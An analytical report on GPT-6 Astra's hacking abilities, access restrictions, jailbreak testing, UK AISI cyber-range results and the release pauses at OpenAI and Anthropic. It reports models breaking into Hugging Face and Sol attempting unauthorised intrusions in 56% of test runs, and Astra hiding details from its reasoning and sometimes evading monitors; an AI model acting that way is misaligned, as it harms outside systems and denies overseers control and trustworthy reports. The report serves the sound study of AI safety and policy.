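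The most direct evidence comes from two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

In the browser experiment, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and chain them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. It did so in another 12 hours. In the operating-system experiment, Astra took under 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened kernel and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

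Irregular, an outside laboratory, also found a large improvement. It reports in the System Card that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on a test of long, multi-stage attacks, up from 27%. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges on real systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

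Whether this amounts to Critical depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". OpenAI has described two complete chains against hardened targets, a striking result but hardly "many". Still, OpenAI's reading seems the sensible one, because rating a model too high causes some delay and friction, while rating it too low could expose a great deal of software before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Restricted access and the default product

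Ordinary customers can't get most of this from Astra. OpenAI's published scores on ExploitBench and on the 20 recent flaws are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access. The System Card also compares what the default product and Daybreak Blue will do, and gives a separate figure for jailbreaks.

| Measure | Configuration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exploits completed | default product | 5% | 2.4% |
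| Demonstration exploits completed | Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Attack-simulation tasks completed | default product | 8% | 7.4% |
| Attack-simulation tasks completed | Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | model alone, without production safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |

Astra is far better than Sol at building exploits, but by default it gives slightly less help with them. So OpenAI withheld more from general users as the model's skill grew. Programmers can still use Astra to review code and write patches.

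For users outside trusted access, OpenAI's classifiers restrict "scaled agentic vulnerability research" as well as chained exploits, while Anthropic lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's rule targets the repetition that distinguishes a large search from an ordinary repair, but it is hard to say how many files a customer can check before a security review becomes "scaled" research.

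The jailbreak figure measures only the model's own refusals on a fixed set of attack prompts. The share that got through fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and in the real product those prompts would still have to pass the classifiers. However, OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models, so Sol was bound to look weak on them. The company guarded against one source of exaggeration by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. The improvement is probably real, but an attacker who writes new prompts for Astra may succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

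Astra also has a monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, which can interrupt legitimate work. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may let the user review the action and continue, but a task run through the API from a company's own software ends. False alarms are therefore more disruptive for programmers who build their own scaffolds than for those who use OpenAI's products.

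### The UK institute's hardest network

On 1 December AISI published its results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose security design had been reviewed. Earlier ranges contained a planned route for the attacker, but AISI included none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in.

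GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, broke in on all 12 attempts. The original Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol failed every time. Even a perfect record over 12 attempts leaves some uncertainty. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage it about once in twenty tries, since

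$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$$

The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A criminal group could easily afford either amount.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show what a customer could do with the default product or how the models would fare against a security team that responds to alarms. It does lend some support to OpenAI's Critical rating, mainly on the second condition, which covers attacks carried out from start to finish. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security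 Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Astra had been on sale for almost three months by then. Sol, which never broke in, had gone on general sale only eight weeks before Astra. A jump in ability that large between two releases is a good reason to test each model before its launch, because the previous model's record is weak evidence of what the next one can do.

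### What the delays bought

OpenAI's attack testing gives the clearest evidence that Astra's delay was useful. The company's automated attackers had access to the model's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders don't. These attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI put countermeasures in place. Four outside firms then looked for a severe jailbreak and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. If OpenAI had launched in early August, some of the weaknesses its attackers found might have been in the product. But OpenAI doesn't separate the work that needed the extra weeks from the work it would have done anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much the delay added.

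Defenders gained little from the wait itself. Sol's partners had a 13-day lead. With Astra, even the chosen testers got advanced cyber access only around the time of the general release. The testers' advantage comes from the restrictions on everyone else, and it will last as long as those restrictions work. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its partners a nine-week head start in April.

General users also lost less than they had with Mythos Preview. While they waited for Astra they could use Sol, and from 24 July they could buy Opus 5, which was then among the best coding models available. Interruptions from Astra's safeguards may end up hindering programmers more than the 27-day wait did, since they continue after the launch.

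Competing models did not obviously cancel the benefit of the delays. Fable 5 was offline until 1 July, so for part of Sol's preview the government was holding back the strongest models of both companies. During Astra's delay, anyone could use Opus 5, which was very good at finding flaws, but it was weaker at exploiting them and had its own classifiers. Open models are the bigger concern because nobody can enforce safeguards on them, but Kimi K3, the one that the British and American institutes tested, had never reached the last stage of ExploitBench.

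Open models will probably catch up. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but cautions that these may not hold for the jumps in capability that began with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 took about four months to match Opus 4.6. If Astra's lead lasts as long, an open model will match its cyber skill around the start of January 2027. In that case, the four-week delay means Astra will be sold with better safeguards for about four months before an open model catches up. That seems to justify the delay, provided the safeguards hold.

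A company that delays alone also gives its competitors time. In August Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

### Reasons other than hackers

OpenAI delayed Astra partly because customers might misuse it and partly because its models might attack outsiders without being asked. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The company's explanations of how much this incident mattered are not fully consistent. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. On 1 September a spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", after which OpenAI took extra time to make the launch safe.

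The training pause in particular was more about the models' own conduct than about criminals. OpenAI wanted stronger evidence that its models would respect limits before it trained them further. In a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried in 56% of runs to break into surrounding systems it had no permission to touch, while Astra never did. As with GPT-6 Cyber, this restraint prevents accidents but not deliberate misuse.

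This protection relies partly on OpenAI reading the model's written reasoning to catch unauthorised actions, which became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to hide what it was doing. This directly affects the safeguards for which OpenAI delayed the release. OpenAI launched Astra anyway, noting that it broke fewer rules overall and that the evasions came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told it to evade monitoring.

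### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic was also holding back models by 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use. These systems also cover dangers such as biological weapons, so hacking is probably not the only reason for this pause either. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

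The same essay describes two measures that are separate from the release pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

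Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think much longer delays are needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Using its model, the group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This is a serious objection if the aim is to slow AI progress as a whole, but it matters less for the release pause, which could keep criminals from using a new model's exploit skills even if research continued at full speed.

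Anthropic's customers lose nothing from the pause for now. Fable 5.2 went on sale three weeks before it and remained available, with the full skill of Mythos 5.2 and classifiers restricting its use. Customers will lose out when Anthropic finishes a better model and doesn't sell it to them, while its own researchers can start using that model after two weeks.

Anthropic tied the pause to the quality of its filters and set no end date. That is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks, which can run out before the filters are ready. But Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough, as it did with Fable 5 in June.
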